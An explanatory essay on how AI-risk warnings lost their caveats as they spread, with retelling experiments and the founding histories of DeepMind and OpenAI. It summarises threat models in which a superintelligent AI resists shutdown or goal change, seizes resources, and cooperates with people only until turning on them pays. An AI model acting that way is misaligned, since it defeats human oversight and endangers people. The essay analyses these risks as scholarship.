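# How warnings about AI risk were distorted or had the opposite of their intended effect

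## What did the warnings about AI say, and when is an idea taken up wrongly?

Some researchers have long warned that machines much more capable than people could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, begin their account with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a clever enough machine could improve its own intelligence, use that gain to find further improvements, and soon far surpass people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to develop that idea into a detailed argument. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, place both men at the origin of AI safety as a research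 field.

Powerful people read the warnings. Some of them founded AI companies, and governments later adopted parts of the same vocabulary. Some of what followed looks close to the opposite of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had asked for. Whether the warnings caused this, and whether anyone misunderstood them, depends first on what the two men wrote.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Some writers, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in almost every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice.

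### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these while its only goal was to calculate more decimal places of pi. Moral facts, if there are any, would not rule this out, since the machine might plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty would let those facts motivate it.

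The thesis is narrower than it sounds because it concerns only what is logically possible, and even there Bostrom allows exceptions (a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). It gives no probability that any real AI will have bizarre goals. Designers might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but Bostrom worries that one whose only goal is to calculate pi is probably easier to build.

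A pi calculator would be dangerous because some means are useful for nearly every goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. With more computers, the machine could calculate more digits, and people might stop it by switching it off. It would therefore have reason to take resources and resist people even if it had no malice. It may even cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them when doing so would yield more.

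This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and it too has conditions. An agent with powerful rivals may find that expansion is not worthwhile. An agent may also rewrite its own goals, for instance so that others can trust it as a partner. The paper introduces the thesis with the phrase "almost any intelligent agent", but its formal statement a few lines later uses only the word "many". The claim that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power falls between the two in strength.

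Some warnings concerned control. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He imagined researchers who accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding why they work, and who have just as little reason to expect the result to be friendly. He argued that catastrophe comes from mistakenly believing the problem is solved, and that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if the builder is aware of not knowing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) added that there would probably be only one attempt, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so a method of control has to exist before the system does.

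The book opens with a fable that makes this point. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl as a helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, but the flock flies off regardless. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. But the few sparrows who stay behind soon find that it is very hard to work out how to tame owls without one to practise on. The fable, which comes before the preface, therefore contains a reason to build AI in order to learn how to control it.

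The last part of the argument concerns whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition, under which the project's advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argues that whether any project gets such a lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. With gaps of that size, the leader would complete a takeoff lasting days before the runner-up began its own, but several projects would go through a takeoff lasting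 decades at the same time.

At intermediate takeoff speeds, a modest lead can still be enough. Bostrom supposes a takeoff of twelve months and a leader six months ahead of its rival. The leader's system improves fairly slowly for nine months, then reaches a crossover point, after which it improves mostly through its own efforts. Three months later it is strongly superintelligent. The rival is then six months into its own takeoff, three months short of the crossover.

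All of this is conditional, as early readers noticed. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an instalment of an online reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would probably produce a decisive advantage, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such fast change. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in his *Superintelligence review* that the book "hardly settles the issue". Retellings also easily lose the point that the AI itself may hold the advantage. In his preface, Bostrom writes of a superintelligent agent that attains it, and the people who finish first gain nothing if nobody has solved the problem of controlling that agent.

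### What the authors recommended, and how sure they were

Bostrom wrote that people could, in principle, build a superintelligence that protects human values, and would have strong reason to do so. The Oxford Martin School (2014) presented his book as an inquiry into how humanity could achieve a "controlled detonation". Bostrom did not recommend that nobody ever build superintelligence, but he wanted the control problem solved first, and he wanted the builders to collaborate because he thought a race would be ruinous.

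He explained the reason with a simple game. Several teams compete to build superintelligence, and each decides how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. A team's performance is its capability minus the slowdown from its precautions, and the team with the best performance builds the first AI. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so the only stable outcome, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice, is that no team takes any. The danger is smaller when differences in capability matter more, because skipping precautions is then less likely to change which team wins. It is also smaller when the teams have a stake in each other's success.

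Bostrom observes that a project with no actual rivals will still race in this sense if it believes it has competitors. He thinks the Allies would have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one.

*Superintelligence* also contains an argument for haste, which a reader who favors speed could quote accurately. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well could probably prevent that. Bostrom concedes that speed looks desirable, even at some added risk to the species, if only the interests of existing people count. From an impersonal perspective that includes future generations, he tentatively finds faster progress in computer hardware undesirable.

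Yudkowsky's recommendations changed more than once. MIRI recounts that its founders set it up in 2000 to accelerate smarter-than-human AI as much as they could. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he recognized the danger in AI designs he had proposed in 1997. Participants in a 2025 online discussion, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, recall that around 2004 MIRI meant to build a friendly superintelligence itself, before anyone could build an unfriendly one. Today he and his co-author Nate Soares reject racing altogether. The page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, states that "It doesn't matter who 'wins' the race", because everyone dies. Setting out to build safe AI first therefore followed Yudkowsky's example in 2005 but goes against his advice now.

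Bostrom and Yudkowsky both acknowledged uncertainty. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", Bostrom wrote in his preface, adding that he had placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately and that even all of them together were not enough. He did not claim that a breakthrough was near. He thought only that the alternatives were worse, especially the view that the subject could safely be ignored, and he asked readers not to mistake each new idea for the nearest cliché. Yudkowsky granted in 2006 that AI "is not settled science" and that he had almost no earlier literature to cite, although he took the lack of reliable estimates as a reason for more worry.

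### Distorted and perverse uptake

Uptake is the use of an idea by people with power to act on it, such as founders, funders, officials and legislators. Fidelity is how much of the idea survives in the version they act on. Part of an idea can be lost early, even with a willing reader. Yudkowsky put his case to the economist Bryan Caplan as a list of statements to accept or deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements under the first heading too full of jargon to judge and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. In fact, one was about which goals an intelligence can serve, and another was about whether moral knowledge motivates by itself.

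We can judge how faithfully an idea was taken up in each case by asking whether the adopter kept the central claim, kept the main qualification, and acted in the direction the source recommended. A qualification counts as main if removing it would change what a sensible reader ought to do. Forgetting Bostrom's exceptions to the orthogonality thesis does no harm, but a reader who forgets that a decisive advantage depends on the speed of takeoff, or that the AI might be the one to hold it, will see that advantage as a prize to win instead of a conditional danger.

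An idea's uptake is distorted when people act on a version that has lost or changed an essential part of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He keeps Bostrom's central claim but drops the condition, with "will" in place of "may", and he urges democracies to stay ahead in a race that Bostrom wanted to avoid. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger, asking whether humanity will avoid destroying itself on the way, but an official who acts on his version is acting on a different idea from Bostrom's.

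Perverse uptake occurs when an idea produces the outcome it was meant to prevent, whether or not anyone misunderstood it. Suppose a founder reads *Superintelligence* closely and accepts all of it, including the hedges. She concludes that somebody will build superintelligence, that most of the likely builders are careless, and that she would be less so. She therefore starts a company. This adds a team to the race in Bostrom's game, and he says the number of competitors is one of the factors that make a race more severe. Her rivals now have another reason to hurry. She may not have misread anything, but if every other careful reader reasons as she does, they will create the crowded race they all wanted to avoid.

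She is a made-up example, but the people who thought most about founding such companies heard the argument more directly. The people Bostrom thanks for extensive discussions include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI.

Even publishing a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. The forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that hostility between states would make AI more dangerous, but cautioned against popularising the point "too openly lest we accelerate the race". A government that learns why a race is dangerous may also realise that its rivals could already be racing, and speed up its own work in response.

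A warning can also be distorted without having the opposite of its intended effect. A donor who pays for research on controlling AI because he thinks robots will come to hate people has misunderstood the argument, but he is still supporting the work that the warning was meant to encourage.

### Did the idea change what anyone did?

None of this establishes whether an idea caused what its adopters did. An adopter can repeat an idea faithfully and do exactly what he would have done anyway. The effect that matters here is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the idea, which nobody can observe directly.

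Wording is weak evidence of whether someone took an idea from the warnings. Mateusz notes that advocates of racing typically do not use Bostrom's phrase even when they mean the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for example, wrote of "robust military superiority". Talk of a race also doesn't have to come from fear of superintelligence. In 2020, a US congressional committee recommended winning an AI race with China, about four years before the argument from decisive advantage became prominent.

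A traceable chain of persuasion is much better evidence, and *Superintelligence* describes one. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. Without Szilárd and his few allies, the Manhattan Project would plausibly have started later. Roosevelt stayed sceptical that the bomb would work even after the project had reached full scale, so a government can act on an idea that its leader doubts.

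It also matters which of an author's actions is supposed to have had the effect. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguishes Yudkowsky's attempt to build a friendly AI from his loud insistence that superintelligence was possible and important. The participant doubts that the attempt sped anyone up, but finds the case against the publicity much stronger.

The cases to come, by date:

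- 2010: the founding of DeepMind
- 2012 onward: the paperclip example, which Bostrom used in *The Superintelligent Will*
- 2015: the founding of OpenAI
- 2020s: the language of AI safety in the hands of companies and governments
- 2024: a US commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI
- 2026: President Trump's statements on winning at AI

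## How do ideas lose their qualifications as they spread?

Bostrom could not control what readers of *Superintelligence* repeated, however carefully he hedged it. Claims often lose their caveats as people retell them, which the researcher Stefan Schubert called "hedge drift". These caveats include words such as "slightly", assumptions the conclusion depends on, and limits on where it applies.

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) traces the well-known "4% rule" for retirement savings to a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later said he was surprised by how quickly people dropped his caveats and turned the finding into a rule.

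Ideas can lose their qualifications without anyone lying, although Schubert suspects that some authors welcome the loss. Other people spread the bold version, which attracts attention, and the author can point to the hedges if anyone objects.

### Channels and selection

One explanation is that the channels that spread an idea, such as the press, can drop its qualifications. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had this problem early. Its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, popularised "earning to give", which means seeking a high income to donate more of it. The organisation always thought that only a minority of people should do this, but the press preferred a simpler version, and many people came to know 80,000 Hours mainly for that advice.

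In response, the Centre for Effective Altruism adopted what Vaughan (2017) called the fidelity model. It ranks channels by how much nuance they carry, based on how many ideas people can cover, how deeply they can discuss them, how much feedback they get, and whether the setting makes them willing to change their minds. A long conversation in person does well on all four criteria, unlike a heated political argument on Twitter, which fails every one. Accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that nuance survives, because a newspaper can print an author's sentence exactly and still leave out the pages of argument that qualified it.

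Writing for Convergence Analysis in 2020, Michael Aird used the term "memetic downside risks" for unintended harm that comes from how ideas evolve as people copy, alter and choose among them. He expects simple, salient, useful and seemingly useful versions of an idea to outcompete others. Simple versions are easier to remember and pass on, and salient ones stand out, often because they frighten people. Versions that are useful, or only look useful, seem worth sharing. For example, a report that a treatment definitely cures cancer looks more useful than one that mentions an unrepresentative sample. Some changes are also random errors, as in a game of telephone.

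To illustrate salience, Aird describes a researcher who gives careful reasons to worry about AGI. Several newspapers cover her. The most widely shared articles have a picture of the Terminator and a headline announcing extinction within 20 years, and they omit her proposed strategies for reducing the risk. Other newspapers then copy those articles. The researcher may have been careful with every journalist, and some of the journalists may have been careful too, but most people see the careless version.

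The example is partly hypothetical, but it is consistent with the results of *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018). When people retold stories in a chain, they preserved how surprising a story was quite accurately, whether or not they kept the facts that had made it surprising.

### What happens when people retell a message

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tested retelling directly with 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person read six press articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second in an open conversation with no time limit. The second talked to the third, and so on. In a chain that the paper presents as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position and three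 reached the end, all distorted. People added seven more pieces along the way, two of which also reached the end.

Across all the chains, the chance that a piece of information would disappear was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per retelling. The chains' messages also became less alike, with about 53% of one chain's message missing from another's at the first position and 87% by the tenth.

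The tone of messages about triclosan lasted better than the facts in them. Negative statements faded more slowly than positive ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, though the correlation was weak (0.25), and listeners then moved their opinions a little under halfway towards the tone of what they had heard. In simulations, these two tendencies eventually made most messages either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, and even a neutral message could end up at either extreme.

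These results are some evidence against the fidelity model, which ranks long in-person conversations among the most accurate ways to spread ideas. The participants had such conversations, and most of the information was still lost. But they knew almost nothing about triclosan beforehand and had no stake in getting it right, whereas the Centre had in mind conversations with people who know the subject well.

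How a message changes as it spreads also depends on its subject. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, with food additives, which they dread less. In the study, 154 participants in 14 chains passed written messages from one person to the next. The first person in each chain read four documents that together contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, against 65% of those about food additives, and the negative share rose significantly along the chain only for nuclear energy. Jagiello and Hills describe dread risks as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Human extinction caused by AI fits that description, so retellings of warnings about it would probably keep the alarm and lose whatever balanced it.

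Graeber and colleagues compared how well a claim and its caveats survive retelling, which neither of the experiments above did. They used forecasts about house prices and a retailer's revenue, and separately varied whether each forecast was for a rise or a fall and whether the speaker sounded reliable. A reliable speaker might say "definitely" and cite good evidence, while an unreliable one might say "possibly" and admit to low confidence. They asked 540 people to listen and record a retelling, and offered a bonus for faithful ones. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling.

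People who heard the original forecasts could easily tell the reliable ones from the unreliable ones, rating their reliability 1.18 standard deviations apart. Among people who heard retellings, that difference shrank by about 90%, to 0.12. Retellings preserved the forecast itself much better. The gap between how people understood the upward and downward forecasts fell by about a third, from 1.37 standard deviations to 0.88.

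Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable than they were, and reliable ones seem less reliable. It did not make everything sound more certain, as the term "hedge drift" might suggest. If the same is true of AI warnings, a speculative claim about takeoff will gain authority as it spreads, and a well-supported claim made alongside it will lose some.

When Graeber and colleagues asked directly, the people who had dropped the caveats still remembered how reliable the speaker had sounded. They also rated reliability as important as the forecast, and most expected it to be easier to convey. But it didn't come to mind while they were talking, and longer retellings mostly added detail about the arguments. When a note on the recording screen reminded people to mention both the forecast and its reliability, they no longer lost more information about the reliability than about the forecast.

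One reason may be that hedges sound alike, which would make each one harder to remember. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, the researchers found that statements about reliability resembled each other about 40% more closely than statements of substance did. If this explanation is right, a specific condition such as "only if the takeoff lasts days" should survive better than "probably". The experiment varied how reliable the speaker sounded and did not test such conditions.

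### A worked example

Small losses add up quickly. The following numbers are illustrative, though they are close to the rate that Moussaïd and colleagues measured after the first steps of their chains. Suppose that each retelling keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8. The caveat then survives five retellings with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Bostrom's claim about a decisive strategic advantage could easily need four caveats: the takeoff has to be fast, the lead has to be long enough, the AI itself may be the one to gain the advantage, and somebody has to solve the control problem first. If people keep each caveat independently with probability 0.33, the chance that they keep all four is 0.33⁴, or about 1%. Losing any one of them could be enough to distort how people understand the claim.

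The 1% figure assumes that each caveat is kept or dropped independently of the others, which is a strong assumption. A careless person probably drops several caveats at once and a careful person keeps them all, so the full set is more likely to survive. If the four always survived or vanished together, the figure would be 33%. On the other hand, 0.8 may be too high for hedges. Only 30% to 45% of the retellings that Graeber and colleagues collected contained any statement about reliability. If each retelling kept a caveat with probability one third, the caveat would survive five retellings about 0.4% of the time.

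A single chain is also a poor model of how most people hear about an idea. In the 2025 preprint *Social Transmission along Multiple Pathways Promotes Information Fidelity and Reduces Divisiveness*, Neu, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues had people retell a long scientific text through networks of different shapes. When the text could reach people by several pathways, it lost less information, and participants in separate networks agreed more about what it contained. Even minimal redundancy in the pathways helped.

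In the illustrative example, each person who knows the caveat leaves it out with a probability of 0.2, so someone who hears from three such people has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of missing it. Hearing from several people helps much less if they seldom mention the caveat. If each person mentions it with a probability of one third, three informed sources produce only one mention per listener on average, and the caveat slowly disappears because some listeners hear it more than once and others never do.

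*It happened to a friend of a friend* (2020), a study of rumours, modelled the same effect with transmission rates from its own experiments. An inaccurate detail, that the story came from a credible friend of a friend, could persist over long chains once each person heard the rumour from three others, and the study warns against generalising too quickly from the heavy losses in single chains. Extra sources can therefore preserve mistakes as well as caveats. They also help only if they are independent, so hearing from three officials who have all read the same opinion piece is closer to having one source than three.

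### Choosing the useful part

In the chain experiments, people passed a message on because a researcher had asked them to. A founder or a minister, who has no such instructions, can read the whole argument, remember every caveat, and still use only the part that serves an aim she already had.

*Learning from Abroad* (2000), by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh, describes three ways policy transfer can fail when one government borrows a policy from another. The borrower may know too little about the original policy, leave out elements that made it work, or ignore differences between the two countries. In 1979, Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, described a cruder practice, in which people who have already made up their minds use research as ammunition.

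Both accounts apply to ideas about AI. An official who adopts Bostrom's idea that a lead in AI could be decisive, but leaves out his plea for collaboration, has borrowed incompletely. If the official already wanted a larger technology budget, Bostrom's argument is also ammunition. Both can happen even if the official heard the argument accurately.

People who forget an idea's caveats should lose convenient and inconvenient ones alike, but people who choose among them will keep the ones that help their case. Someone who wants to build superintelligence would tend to keep the point that it could go very well and drop the point that the control problem must be solved first, and someone who wants to ban it would tend to do the reverse. If someone had a plan before she learned of the idea, the idea probably changed how she defended the plan more than it changed the plan.

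The chain experiments found a weak form of this, since people shifted the message about triclosan towards their own opinions even though they had nothing to gain. The tendency could plausibly be stronger when a company or a defence budget is at stake, but the experiments did not test that.

Sometimes the adopter wants the thing the warning was about. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls it an attention hazard when merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for the most effective ones, and experts who worry publicly about a particular weapon shorten the search. But Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

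The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message from documents found on a computer, which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to his colleague `Atif on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed chemical and biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because their enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple it was to make them from ordinary materials. The following month, the two men started a programme to develop such weapons.

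The message is unusually good evidence of influence because people rarely state so plainly where they got an idea. It is still one man's account, and the programme's budget of $2,000 to $4,000 suggests a small effort. Al-Zawahiri understood the warnings. He learned from them that the weapons were dangerous and easy to make, which was what worried the people who issued them, but their recommendation to guard against the weapons was of no use to him.

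### Do these mechanisms apply to people in power?

Many critics of memetics, the study of how ideas replicate and evolve, dismiss its insights as either common sense or speculation, and Aird accepts that both criticisms partly apply to his own account. They apply most to "usefulness", because any version that spreads must have been useful to somebody in some way, so the claim that useful versions spread rules out very little. Simplicity and salience are easier to test, because a researcher can count the words or the alarming sentences in each version before seeing which one spreads most. The results of the chain experiments don't depend on memetics.

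The anthropologist Dan Sperber has long argued that people rebuild an idea from what they hear and what they already believe, rather than copying it. Moussaïd and colleagues cite an early demonstration by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which British participants gradually changed a Native American story until it fitted their own culture.

People do copy some things closely. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) points to techniques whose workings a learner cannot see, and to preschool children, who imitate more closely when an adult presents an action as a convention. But people who repeat an argument about superintelligence usually put it in their own words instead of memorizing it.

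If people rebuild ideas, a caveat has no fixed chance of survival, which changes the worked example. A caveat that clashes with an audience's beliefs may disappear at the first retelling, while a knowledgeable listener may restore a missing one they expected to hear. Jagiello and Hills found that people who already knew more about a topic passed on less negative messages. By contrast, an audience that already thinks in terms of arms races is likely to turn almost any claim about a decisive lead into a claim about an arms race. These losses are easier to predict than random ones because they depend on who is listening.

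Officials and founders also differ from strangers in a laboratory because they can read the book itself. Reading the source is a common remedy. In Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*, Melumad, who has studied how news turns negative in retelling, says she urges her friends to read the original article.

Jagiello and Hills tested whether returning to the source would correct the distortion. They split each chain in two at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person received the original documents along with the latest message. The rate of distortion was 20% in that branch and 61% in the other. But in the nuclear chains, the documents did not restore the original balance of positive and negative statements, and the two branches did not differ significantly in that balance. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the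 message apparently influenced how people read the source when they received both together.

Even people with access to the source may not use it. Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 retrospective by the research organisation RAND on the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. RAND concluded that the executive summary left out several of the estimate's qualifiers, and that people treated the conclusions as increasingly definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. The passage does not show whether the officials overlooked the qualifiers or preferred a firm answer.

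## Did warnings about superintelligence lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI could learn about the warnings first-hand. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, moved in the same circle as Yudkowsky. Elon Musk had discussed AI with Bostrom before *Superintelligence* came out, and Sam Altman recommended the book on his blog a few months before he proposed the project that became OpenAI. If the founders acted on a weakened version of the warnings, they had probably weakened it themselves.

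The evidence about OpenAI is better, because a lawsuit made many of its founders' private emails public. The evidence about DeepMind is mostly what people later told journalists.

### DeepMind and its first investors

Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Their stated mission was to "solve intelligence".

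Legg left the clearest record of fear about AI. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and won a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

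The interview also suggests how someone with those fears could help run an AI company. The interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI friendly before trying to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". The sparrows who stay behind in Bostrom's fable have the same difficulty. Legg also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, companies and governments might "start to secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

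The interview shows that he took the danger seriously and saw no conflict between that and building AI. He gave it after founding DeepMind, so it does not prove that fear was his reason for doing so.

Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, long before he met anyone from the Singularity Institute. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby 2026) tells DeepMind's history through his career. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that the young Hassabis turned down a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money because he preferred to study computer science. The warnings cannot have given him his ambition, but they may have influenced how he thought he could pursue it safely. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes Mallaby's description of Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd". Even so, he shared its assumption that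 the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world in which a single decision-maker has the final say. Hassabis imagined a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, which is fairly close to the collaboration Bostrom wanted.

The clearest link between DeepMind and the people who issued the warnings is Yudkowsky's role in connecting the company with the investor Peter Thiel. According to a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, which retells Mallaby's account, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. The journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist*, also credits Yudkowsky in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel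 and with inspiring one of its founders.

Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at the Council. In that version, Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit, interested him by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day. Whether or not Yudkowsky introduced them in person, his institute brought the two men together, because it ran the Summit and Thiel was one of its donors.

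Thiel paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby called the sum derisory but said that Hassabis had "no plan B", since nobody else was crazy enough to invest in a company whose first product was more than a decade away. If that is right, the introduction was very valuable. But it worked because Yudkowsky knew a rich man, and Thiel could invest without accepting any argument about danger. His later behaviour looks like that of an ordinary contrarian investor. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found AI too expensive and too mainstream.

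Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on AI risk, is a better example of a worried investor. R&D World lists him with Thiel and Musk among DeepMind's early backers. When a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave a similar impression, Tallinn corrected it in the comments, saying that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

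Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them. In Mallaby's account, Musk said his project was the most important in the world because a colony on Mars would save humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk there. After a long silence, Musk said, "I think I want to do AI, too", and he later tried to buy DeepMind. The dialogue is probably tidier than the real conversation. If it is roughly accurate, it is an example of an attention hazard in which the person drawing attention to the danger was himself building AI.

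Musk's small stake in DeepMind also helped to interest Google in the company, because he boasted about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Google bought DeepMind at the beginning of 2014 for £400 million. Hassabis had turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computers. Hassabis asked Google for a committee to oversee how it used DeepMind's AI, and invited Musk to join the committee.

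### What Musk and Altman believed before OpenAI

Musk tried to buy DeepMind some months before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so the book cannot have started his interest in AI, though it may have strengthened his fear. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with Bostrom, Musk and others worried about AI. Musk gave $10 million that month for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to Bostrom's argument, cites the gift as a sign that serious people had begun to listen.

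This was what the warnings had asked for. By November 2015 Musk wanted the new AI lab to announce a commitment of $1 billion, a hundred times as much, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave OpenAI about $38 million.

Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups. He told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If this recollection from ten years later is accurate, he wanted to build AGI at around the time he was learning why it might be dangerous, and possibly earlier. Hagey traces some of his interest to Thiel's complaint that technology was stagnating, which had nothing to do with the risk of extinction. The complaint pushed Altman to back more ambitious companies, including AI companies.

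Early in 2015 Altman published two blog posts that repeat the warnings with unusual accuracy. *Machine intelligence, part 1* calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman explains that the machine need not be evil to be dangerous, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He also keeps the uncertainty about takeoff, saying that progress might be gradual or might suddenly "go vertical", and he recommends *Superintelligence* as the best thing he has seen on the subject.

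In the second post he proposed that governments monitor the leading projects, fund safety research, and require precautions such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no outside connection. He did not think a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time.

### The email of 25 May 2015

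About three months later Altman sent Musk a much shorter argument. It appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails that became public through the lawsuit or that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side had reasons to release some emails and not others, and several of the emails refer to phone calls that left no record.

Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that it could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers and pay them like start-up employees if it succeeded, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably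 worth a conversation".

With its missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will develop advanced AI whatever anyone does.
2. It matters a great deal who develops it first.
3. Google is likely to be first, and someone else would be better.
4. A new project could beat Google without making the outcome worse in some other way.

The first premise is a stronger version of a claim in the warnings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, but this doesn't mean that nobody can affect when. Bostrom's tentative preference for slower hardware progress would be pointless if the date were fixed. Altman's own proposals for regulation also assumed governments could influence how companies developed AI. In his email, he goes from claiming that people cannot prevent AI forever to proposing a plan to build it soon, without considering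 delay.

The idea that being first matters does come from the warnings. Altman had written in his second post that what happened with the first superhuman system seemed very important. But Bostrom argued that the size of the first project's advantage depends on the speed of takeoff, and that the advantage helps the builders only if they can control the system. Altman's email mentions neither condition. Without the condition about control, who wins seems to matter much more than it does in Bostrom's argument.

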